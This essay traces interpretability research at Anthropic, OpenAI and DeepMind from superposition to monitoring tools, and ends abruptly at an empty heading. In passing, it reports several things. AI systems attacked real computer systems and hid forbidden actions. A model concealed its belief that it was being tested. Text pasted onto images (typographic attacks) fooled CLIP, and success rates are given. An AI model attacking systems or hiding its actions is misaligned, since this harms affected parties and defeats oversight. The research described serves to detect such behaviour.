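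Neither paper solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, which Olah had studied at OpenAI. In September 2022, the team studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features it had chosen. When features rarely occurred together, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, such as five features in two dimensions. This showed that superposition can happen, but not how much of the polysemanticity in real models it explains.

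### From full understanding to monitoring

Much of the team's later work followed from the idea of superposition. If the idea is right, researchers have to separate a network's features before they can trace its circuits, usually by training a second network to do so. The team continued the programme of "Zoom In" with better tools and much larger models. In March 2025, Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues still described the team's approach as first identifying the features, then describing the circuits through which they interact.

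Cammarata, a former member of Clarity, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence from InceptionV1, the image classifier he and Olah had studied. He blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak interpretability tools. After making ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It does not contradict the toy models, which showed only that superposition is possible. If it also holds for language models, researchers have spent years trying to untangle networks they could have interpreted directly.

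Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction in 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, Nanda and other colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

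Part of the reason was that developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes while it works through a problem, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". The other part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into text was going well.

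The natural language autoencoder is one tool of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which should be harder to achieve if the description leaves out something important.

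Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions can be wrong because training does not directly reward them for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents try to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. This is close to the auditing game that Olah's team played at OpenAI in 2019, though the newer method skips explaining the circuits.

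The original bet had two parts, which have turned out differently. The first was that a company training large models should employ interpretability researchers and have them work closely with everyone else. More than five years later, the team still exists and examines models before release, and Anthropic uses monitors based on its tools on models in use. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The second part was that patient work on small circuits would add up to an understanding of whole models. In 2021, the largest circuit researchers had understood in detail contained about 50,000 parameters, and GPT-3 was 3.5 million times as large. The team still does basic science, but it no longer bases its plans on closing that gap.

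Olah had allowed for this from the start. He told 80,000 Hours that in the best case, researchers would understand everything inside a powerful model and be confident that none of it was unsafe. Failing that, they might understand one important part, such as whether the model was being manipulative. If that was also too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time, giving developers a chance to start again. The team's work in 2026 is mostly of the third kind, with some of the second.

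## The argument for doing interpretability inside a company that trains large models

Anthropic could have been a research institute that studied other companies' models. It chose to train its own, which cost far more and meant building the kind of system it considered dangerous. Olah defended this choice at length in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. His main argument covered safety research in general, with interpretability as one part of it:

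1. Companies will build larger and larger models whatever Anthropic does.
2. Large models differ in kind from small ones, so some safety problems appear only in large models.
3. The most useful safety research therefore needs access to large models.
4. Researchers who work on models that other people have trained are about one to three years behind.
5. Safety researchers should therefore work closely with the people who scale models up, in the same organisation.

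Olah's example of a difference in kind was that some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions even though they demonstrably contained the right ones. He thought "bullshit" might be a more accurate word for this than "lying". Nobody could have found the problem in a small model, because small models can barely produce coherent text.

Olah's estimate of one to three years covered very different workplaces. At a company that trains large models, a safety team kept apart from the training might be a year behind, or perhaps only six months. Such a team has to build special infrastructure and pay for a lot of computing. It also depends on the few people who know how to handle the model, who are hard to work with while they are still training it. Olah thought universities were much further behind and that their gap was growing. A university lab may have a couple of GPUs and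 nobody who has trained even a moderately large model. His argument therefore counted against doing interpretability in a separate safety department at a big lab as well as at a university.

Some people in AI safety worry that the most important research will be possible only on the first really powerful systems. Olah thought they should welcome a company like Anthropic, because getting access to each model a couple of years sooner would in effect give researchers more time.

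Olah added two secondary arguments. If large models prove so dangerous that the world needs a moratorium, governments will want compelling evidence, and he saw no way to get it without working on large models. He also thought that safe AI could do a great deal about global poverty, neglected diseases and factory farming, and that losing this opportunity could be as great a failure as an AI disaster. The second argument is a reason to build AI carefully rather than not at all, and has little to do with where interpretability researchers should work.

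### The figures

Olah used some made-up figures to show how the parts of the argument combine. One lab spends 5% of its effort on safety. Anthropic spends 50%, and access to large models makes its safety work 20 times as effective. If the two labs are the same size, the ratio of useful safety work is:

(0.50 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 1) = 200

If access adds nothing, the multiplier drops from 20 to 1 and the ratio falls from 200 to 10. Olah also mentioned 70% as a possible share for Anthropic, which would raise the ratio from 200 to 280. The multiplier affects the ratio much more than the share does, and Olah said it mattered most to him.

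Training models would contribute nothing to Anthropic's ratio of 10 to 1. A nonprofit that trained no models and spent all its effort on safety would score 20 to 1 against the same lab. Because Anthropic spends half its effort on other things, it does better than the nonprofit only if access to large models makes its safety research more than twice as effective.

The comparison favors Anthropic in two other ways. A lab that spends 5% on safety may also train large models, which would give its safety team some of the same benefit of access. If the team gets the full benefit, the ratio is again 10 to 1. The figures also compare shares of effort, not total effort. Leaving access aside, a lab ten times Anthropic's size would do as much safety work with its 5% as Anthropic would with its 50%.

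The multiplier may also differ between kinds of research. If access made a quarter of safety work 20 times as effective and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 1 = 5.75, and the ratio would be about 58 to 1. The teams published what they worked on, which provides some evidence of how much interpretability in particular gained from access.

### Which results needed a large model

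Olah gave the study of multimodal neurons, which he had worked on at OpenAI, as an example of research that would have been impossible without a state-of-the-art model. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. In March it released the study's results and the weights of the version studied, RN50x4, while it was still deciding whether to release larger versions. Access let the OpenAI researchers find the neurons first, but a few outsiders found similar ones within months, before the RN50x4 weights were public, in a smaller version of CLIP that anyone could download. Their mentor had worked on the OpenAI study, so they had the expertise but not the newest model.

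The other main results of 2021 and 2022 needed large models even less.

| Result | Models studied | Need for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal neurons (March 2021) | A version of CLIP, though not the largest | Early access helped |
| Framework for transformer circuits (December 2021) | Transformers with at most two layers | None for the main results |
| Induction heads (March 2022) | 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters | None for the ablations; larger models showed how widely the pattern held |
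| Toy models of superposition (September 2022) | Tiny networks trained on artificial data | None |
| Redwood's circuit (November 2022) | GPT-2 small, public since 2019 | None |

The largest model in the induction heads study had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. The abrupt change it described appeared in models with two or more layers but not in models with one, so anyone able to train a very small transformer could have seen it. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah told other researchers that the field's value for safety would probably depend on superposition, and that they could study it without much computing power.

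For interpretability in those two years, the multiplier was therefore probably much closer to 1 than to 20. Large models do behave in qualitatively different ways from small ones, but other kinds of safety research depended on them more. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training, as two examples of methods that work only on large models. It describes the company's circuits work so far as an extension from vision models to "small language models".

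Olah had started small on purpose, hoping to build on well-tested findings later. On this view, access matters most once the methods are good enough to use on a model people care about. They were good enough by 2026, when Anthropic's team used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, which no outsider could have done without the company's consent. The claim that useful research needs large models was mostly wrong about interpretability in 2021 but has been more accurate as a forecast.

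### How far behind outsiders are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, now give outsiders something much closer to the frontier than Olah expected academic labs to have. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on an index that combines many tests. Its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four months. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

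The gap is wider on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test using photographs of furniture assembly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. The model performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on longer exercises it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

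The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the private figure is the better guide. Even so, all these estimates are under one year, the low end of Olah's range.

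These comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the insiders' lead. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Outsiders cannot study such a model, even after a delay, unless the company gives them access.

Researchers also need more than the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece, leaving no room to process text. A university lab with a couple of GPUs cannot run it, so infrastructure, cost and expertise, three of the causes Olah gave for the lag, still hold such labs back. Published weights also usually come only from the finished model. To see induction heads form, Anthropic's researchers needed copies of their models from many points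 during training.

The lag has shrunk to less than a year for well-funded outsiders who are content with released models, but it may not have shrunk much for small academic groups that want to work on the largest ones. How much the lag matters depends on the research. Redwood chose a model more than three years old, which suggests that at least some good interpretability work could be done despite a long delay.

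Interpretability researchers need a model's weights and activations, but they don't have to work for the company that trained it. The company could let outside researchers examine the model on its own servers. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that querying a model through an API was not enough for interpretability, and concluded that the work required developing models internally. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says it has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022. That helps people who study a model's behaviour, but interpretability needs access to the model's internals.

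Olah had considered something similar. In the same interview, he said one advantage of interpretability was that a few organisations could train models and many people could study them, though he wondered how to share the models safely. He compared large models to the Hubble telescope and the particle collider at CERN, which no single research group could build and whole fields have learned to share. If researchers need large models, sharing them this way would provide access without requiring researchers to join a company that competes to build them.

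Anthropic now relies more on a different reason for keeping safety work in-house. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that a frontier company can try out safety practices on its own products, make them cheaper, and so persuade competitors and lawmakers that they are practical. Anyone else, it says, "would simply be theorizing about how to make these practices work". This seems a better argument than the one based on open-weight models lagging behind, because it would hold even if they caught up completely. For interpretability, it supports having people inside the company who turn research into checks on real models, but it gives much less reason to do the basic research there.

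### Speeding up a race

A safety-minded company that trains large models still adds a competitor, and may cause the others to hurry. Olah had a lot of sympathy with this objection. He did not consider progress in capabilities harmful in itself, but he worried about races in which companies cut corners on safety. His colleague Danny Hernandez had found that the computing power used for the largest models was doubling about every three and a half months. Olah thought that one more big spender would reinforce this trend, but only slightly.

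He thought a company's conduct mattered more than how much of its effort went into scaling. Whether it trained models just below the largest or above them mattered, and so did how it presented them, since a flashy demonstration may draw more investment than a dry technical paper. Anthropic showed some restraint of this kind at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

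By February 2026, Anthropic described its strategy as keeping its models among the most capable in the world. It conceded that this might speed up other developers, including some with weaker safeguards. They can train their own models on Claude's outputs (called distillation, which Anthropic forbids), learn from leaks, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success may also attract more investment to the industry, and its orders for computing power may lead suppliers to produce more.

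Anthropic replies that faster progress could reduce risk as well as increase it. It could help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It could also mean that very advanced AI arrives while developers still use roughly today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. But the company says faster progress could also leave less time for governments to regulate and for researchers to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. It says these effects are hard to quantify and does not claim to know whether they raise or lower risk overall.

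The loss of research time weakens Olah's argument. If working inside a company lets researchers study each new model a year earlier, but the company's presence in the market brings dangerous models forward by a year, the researchers have no more time than before. Olah's figures can't settle this because they measure how much safety work a company does, but not how much time everyone loses because of the company. He said that a full calculation would have to include the company's effect on races, but he did not estimate it.

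How bad the trade would be also depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not know where alignment fell between easy and practically impossible. Building more advanced models does little harm if alignment is fairly easy, but if it is nearly impossible, a company that trains ever larger models to learn about the danger may help to create it. Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and said its job in that case would be to provide evidence and raise the alarm, the same argument Olah made about a moratorium.

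Something like this has begun to happen. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause development. An outside institute could not have produced the 80% figure, but Anthropic did not have to look inside a model to find it either. The figure comes from the company's own use of AI to build AI, so it is also evidence of how much Anthropic is contributing to the acceleration.

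*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published after several incidents with its models in 2026, distinguished two kinds of "pacing". One company can put safety before speed when the two conflict, or the whole field can agree on ways to prevent a race to the bottom. The post discusses steps of the first kind that Anthropic had taken. These may make its own models safer, but the race objection is mainly about other companies, which need not slow down just because Anthropic does.

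### Commercial interest

Researchers employed by an AI company may choose questions that help its products, or find it difficult to publish results that embarrass it. The access argument is also open to suspicion because it supports the existence of companies like Anthropic. Olah thought from the beginning that safety work could also be good for business. In 2021 he expected that unreliability would soon hold back the industry more than lack of capability, so a company good at making models trustworthy could earn money from it. That gives the company a reason to pay for research into reliability, but not for research that might show it should stop selling a model.

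Anthropic may have a conflict of interest over open-weight models, because they compete with its products and also let outsiders do interpretability. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that both companies stood to gain from closer scrutiny of such models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the biggest companies from competition. Restrictions on open weights would also leave outside researchers further behind, making the case for working at a closed company look stronger.

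Writing for Anthropic a few days later, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, useful to researchers and others, and said that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that open weights may be riskier, because their use is very hard to monitor and developers cannot withdraw them, but that tests should determine whether they are. Applying the same rule to both kinds of model reasonably answers the charge of protectionism, although a failed test would probably matter more for an open model, because its developer cannot fix it after release.

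Secrecy causes a more everyday conflict. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) withheld some passages because they could help people misuse its models, and others because they were commercially sensitive. It showed all of them to an internal review team and to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for experience with the older model to be a useful guide. It removed some text from that passage to protect its intellectual property, so readers have to take part of the comparison on trust.

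Outside reviewers can reduce this problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's argument about automated research left out an important possibility, that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Such reviews check what a company says about risk, but they have less effect on which research projects it funds, and they work only as long as the company lets reviewers see what it leaves out of the public version.

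### When publishing helps capabilities

Understanding how a model works may help people build a better one. In the induction heads study, for example, researchers altered two-layer transformers to test a causal claim, and the altered models improved at in-context learning earlier in training. Capabilities researchers also look for designs that learn sooner.

Anthropic's policy is to publish safety research and generally keep capabilities research private. In 2021 Olah said the company did not want to hoard safety knowledge, because its purpose was to help other people build safe models too. The policy is sensible, but it depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, and Olah described them as closely intertwined. In its 2023 account, Anthropic mentions a long-running dispute over whether training models on human feedback counts as safety research, since it also makes them more valuable.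 The company believes that it does, and that later safety methods could not have existed without it.

Interpretability research is probably easier to justify publishing than work on human feedback, because most of its early findings described what models had already learned and did not show how to make them more capable. Keeping it secret would also undermine the reason for doing it inside a company. If only insiders can study the newest models, other labs and universities benefit from that access only through what the insiders publish. Anthropic's researchers published their methods and results in 2021 and 2022, but did not release the code for Garcon or the weights of their larger models. Outsiders could repeat the experiments on small transformers by training their own, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of the 13-billion-parameter model.

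## OpenAI after the departures

OpenAI kept several of its interpretability researchers after Chris Olah left in December 2020, but by August 2022 it probably no longer had a dedicated interpretability team. A new team formed inside its alignment group and published its first large project in May 2023.

Clarity, the team Olah had led, continued at least for a while after he left. In March 2021, Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reported on research from the Clarity project and called Gabriel Goh its lead researcher at OpenAI. The research examined multimodal neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. It came out under OpenAI's name, but some of its authors had already left. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists five of its eight authors as OpenAI staff. Of those five, Goh, Nick Cammarata and Michael Petrov had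 worked on the Circuits articles. Shan Carter had moved to a company called Observable, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert gave no affiliation.

Goh discovered the neurons, planned the project and did much of the engineering. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand. But Goh and colleagues wrote that Olah had mentored every member of the team and written one of the sections. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the group could carry on without Olah.

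### What CLIP's neurons respond to

CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*. The researchers studied only the image part, so a neuron described as "responding to a word" responds to a picture of that word.

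For each neuron, the researchers generated an image that strongly activated it, looked up the dataset images that activated it most, and tested which English words, drawn as pictures, had the greatest effect. When a neuron responded to faces, logos and text alike, the generated image was often a meaningless mixture. To fix this, Goh trained a linear probe to recognise one kind of image, such as faces, and used it to steer the generated image towards that kind.

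The team checked 50 neurons from the last layer of this type and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. They could not make sense of the other 6%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share ran from 64% to 88%. Many neurons fell into families for regions of the world, famous people, emotions, art styles, brands and holidays.

The hand labelling showed why looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. One neuron fired most strongly for flags, country names and other symbols of East Africa, but at medium strength, which is much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. The researchers also found a neuron that linked the Middle East with terrorism, and one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI hoped interpretability tools would help developers find such associations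 before they caused harm.

CLIP can also represent things for which it has no neuron. It could often identify photographs from San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. Emotions were often combinations of neurons. "Bored" was roughly the neuron for relaxed plus the one for grumpy, and "jealous" was success plus grumpy. This fits the claim in "Zoom In" that features are directions, and it means that even a complete catalogue of neurons would leave out some of what CLIP can recognise.

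### Fooling CLIP with a written label

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested trying to fool it with text. Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked, even with handwritten labels on real objects. The team called these typographic attacks. For one picture of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After the team printed "pizza" on the picture eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" was 1.5%.

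To measure how often the trick works, they added text to 1,000 photographs in the same eight places and counted how often the model's top answer changed to the intended category:

| Text added | Intended answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers found three of these attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. For instance, the neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Knowing the model's internals let the team predict a failure that they could then test. But this knowledge was not essential, since they found "shark" by trying short category names, which anyone who knew that CLIP could read might have done.

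The test may also overstate CLIP's error. CLIP had to choose one category from a fixed list, so the answer "pizza" doesn't prove that it failed to detect the dog. Still, four years later, *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) described CLIP models as still vulnerable, and warned that text in an image could get larger systems built on them to ignore their safety rules.

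### Interpretability in the 2022 strategy

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published in August of that year, had three pillars:

1. Train AI systems using human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research themselves.

Interpretability appeared only in the plan's list of limitations. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that the plan underemphasized interpretability and robustness, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and asked people with the right background to apply for jobs.

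At the time, training with human feedback had produced much more useful results than interpretability, which had no comparable benefit for OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times as large. The extra training had taken less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Model-written criticism also helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

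The departures also affected alignment and interpretability research differently. The Reflection team, which worked on learning from human judgements, became OpenAI's Alignment team. Of its seven members at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. Several former members of the Clarity team had also stayed, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability, and most of OpenAI's interpretability research had stopped. The company then had about 30 people in alignment research and 100 in capabilities.

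In March 2021, the group around Goh still looked like a team by the five tests. It had staff, its own subject and a recognised name, and it had just added CLIP to Microscope, OpenAI's public website for browsing neurons. It was doubtful that the group had lasting resources, and the next year and a half suggests that it did not. By August 2022, OpenAI had at most a few people working on interpretability, had published no agenda for them, and had publicly admitted that it was spending too little on it. Anthropic had published its first two papers on transformers by then.

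### Using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2

Cammarata started the project that brought interpretability back. According to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, he had the idea of asking GPT-4 what a neuron does and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders, who had joined the Alignment team in 2021 and worked on using models to criticise other models' answers, devised a way to score the explanations. The method has three steps:

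1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads several passages together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 gets only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

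If the description is "words for vehicles", GPT-4 will predict high activations on "truck" and "bus" and low ones elsewhere. But if the neuron actually fires only on vehicle words at the start of a sentence, many of these predictions will be wrong and the score will be lower. The scores help identify descriptions that are plausible but wrong, since nobody could check hundreds of thousands of them by hand.

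OpenAI ran the method on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote them. But the method did worse on larger models.

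Clarity's researchers had spent months on ten curve neurons. The new method covered a whole model but told much less about each neuron, and OpenAI was open about what it left out:

- A short description may be unable to capture a neuron that responds to many things, or to something people have no word for.
- The method describes when a neuron fires, but not what it does to the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause the next word to begin with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.
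- It does not explain what makes the neuron fire. A high-scoring description is only a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar text.
- It needs a lot of computing power.

The second limitation may have been more serious than it seemed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites the 2023 results as one reason researchers moved away from studying neurons. The paper examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If this holds more widely, the 2023 scores were poor partly because the descriptions covered when neurons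 fire instead of what they contribute to the output.

OpenAI presented the project as part of its third pillar, the automation of alignment research, so interpretability entered the company's strategy as work that AI might one day do. The contributor notes suggest that the researchers were largely starting again. Leo Gao and Jeff Wu built what the notes call the initial core internal infrastructure for interpretability, and Goh's only listed contribution was to suggest an activation function for one set of experiments. The paper gave a contact address for interpretability at OpenAI and acknowledged advice from Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team.

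### Through the end of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which gave itself four years to build an automated alignment researcher. Leike, who had come from DeepMind in early 2021, co-led it, as Filan (2023) noted in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The Alignment team joined Superalignment. Saunders later managed four people who studied features in context and released a tool called the Transformer Debugger. He resigned in February 2024. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left that May, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

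OpenAI continued its interpretability work after the departures. In June 2024 it published a method that had separated GPT-4's activations into 16 million features. *Dan Mossing*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes Mossing as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability team. The company was still recruiting for the team in March 2026. Its job advert, *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), said the team wanted to use a model's internal representations to understand its behaviour, and to engineer models whose representations are easier to understand. A later list of OpenAI vacancies puts the interpretability post in the Alignment group. The team has outlasted a separate mission alignment team, whose closure Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

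### Training models to be easier to read

The group's most ambitious published work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), follows the second of those aims. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers to be less tangled from the start, whereas most researchers try to untangle an ordinary model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

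The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the team disabled only the circuit, performance fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

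In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the model produces. The circuit has nine connections.

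A second circuit determines whether a list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The successful prediction is strong evidence for their account of the circuit, much as the hand-built curve detectors were for Clarity's account.

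The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues did not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. The team had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far below the size of GPT-3. A team member wrote in a post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that the long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. The team also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that the sparse model could be used to explain the ordinary one, but those results were preliminary.

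OpenAI released the weights and code, and others have built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

### A second team

| Project | Authors | Authors from Clarity | Network studied |
|---|---|---|---|
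| Multimodal neurons (2021) | 8 | 6, of whom 3 were still at OpenAI | CLIP |
| Automated explanations (2023) | 10 | 2 | GPT-2 |
| Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | 6 | None | Small transformers trained on code |

OpenAI's present team is best seen as a new start, because it came out of the Alignment group, built its own infrastructure and had mostly new people. Cammarata is the main link to Clarity, and without his idea the 2023 project might not have happened. The 2025 work returns to Clarity's ambition of explaining small circuits completely, but Gao and Mossing, the only two of its authors who also worked on the 2023 paper, had not been in Clarity.

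After OpenAI's AI systems caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, the company's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the interpretability startup where Cammarata now works. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that they had considered buying it and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Cammarata argues that ordinary networks are already readable, which, if true, would remove much of the reason for training sparse ones.

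## DeepMind's interpretability project inside its alignment team

Mechanistic interpretability at DeepMind started as one of several projects in an alignment team, and its researchers had to explain how it would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The project grew into a team, which in 2025 gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole models, partly because it was disappointed by the progress.

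### One project among several

In May 2022, DeepMind was hiring for two teams in its technical safety group. The Alignment team looked for ways to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team took the most promising approaches and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. It ran a few large projects, mostly on language models, while the Alignment team ran many small ones and relied on conceptual arguments to judge whether a method could work on much more capable systems. This approach was faster, though the team acknowledged getting less useful feedback from reality.

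Researchers on the Alignment team had a lot of freedom. To start a project, they had to convince their manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) about as well as anything else they could do, and persuade enough colleagues to join. Every new project needed a "theory of change" that explained how it would make such a disaster less likely. The team wanted to avoid interesting conceptual work that never connected with the situations they worried about.

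Interpretability was one of seven current projects that the team described to applicants. Others included building examples of AI systems that learn the wrong goal, and finding out why some networks suddenly start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. The interpretability project was meant to produce tools for understanding large language models, "along similar lines as Anthropic's work", whereas OpenAI's Clarity team had set its own agenda. Anthropic had published its first interpretability paper five months earlier.

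The reference to Anthropic suggests that the work on language models began in late 2021 or early 2022, and it was under way by May. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah of the Alignment team listed mechanistic interpretability among the two teams' work since he joined in late 2020, but described it as "unpublished so far". The teams then had the equivalent of about 20 to 25 full-time staff across all their projects, so only some of those people can have worked on interpretability.

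It is less clear who started the project. Thomas McGrath told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and took up interpretability there. He left in 2023 and later co-founded the startup Goodfire, which credited him with founding DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team when it announced its first funding round. But by early 2023, Vladimir Mikulik was leading the project. McGrath could have founded the team without still being in charge of it then, though Goodfire was raising money and had a reason to describe its chief scientist's past favorably.

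The Scalable Alignment team also had a use for interpretability. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had hoped to use Clarity's results in his research on debate when he worked at OpenAI. At DeepMind, his team planned to have AI systems criticise their own answers. The danger was that a system might produce an answer first and then generate a justification that didn't reflect how it reached the answer. Interpretability tools might help people compare the justification with the actual reasoning. As at OpenAI, Irving's plan could use such tools but relied on others to develop them.

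### Components and enablers

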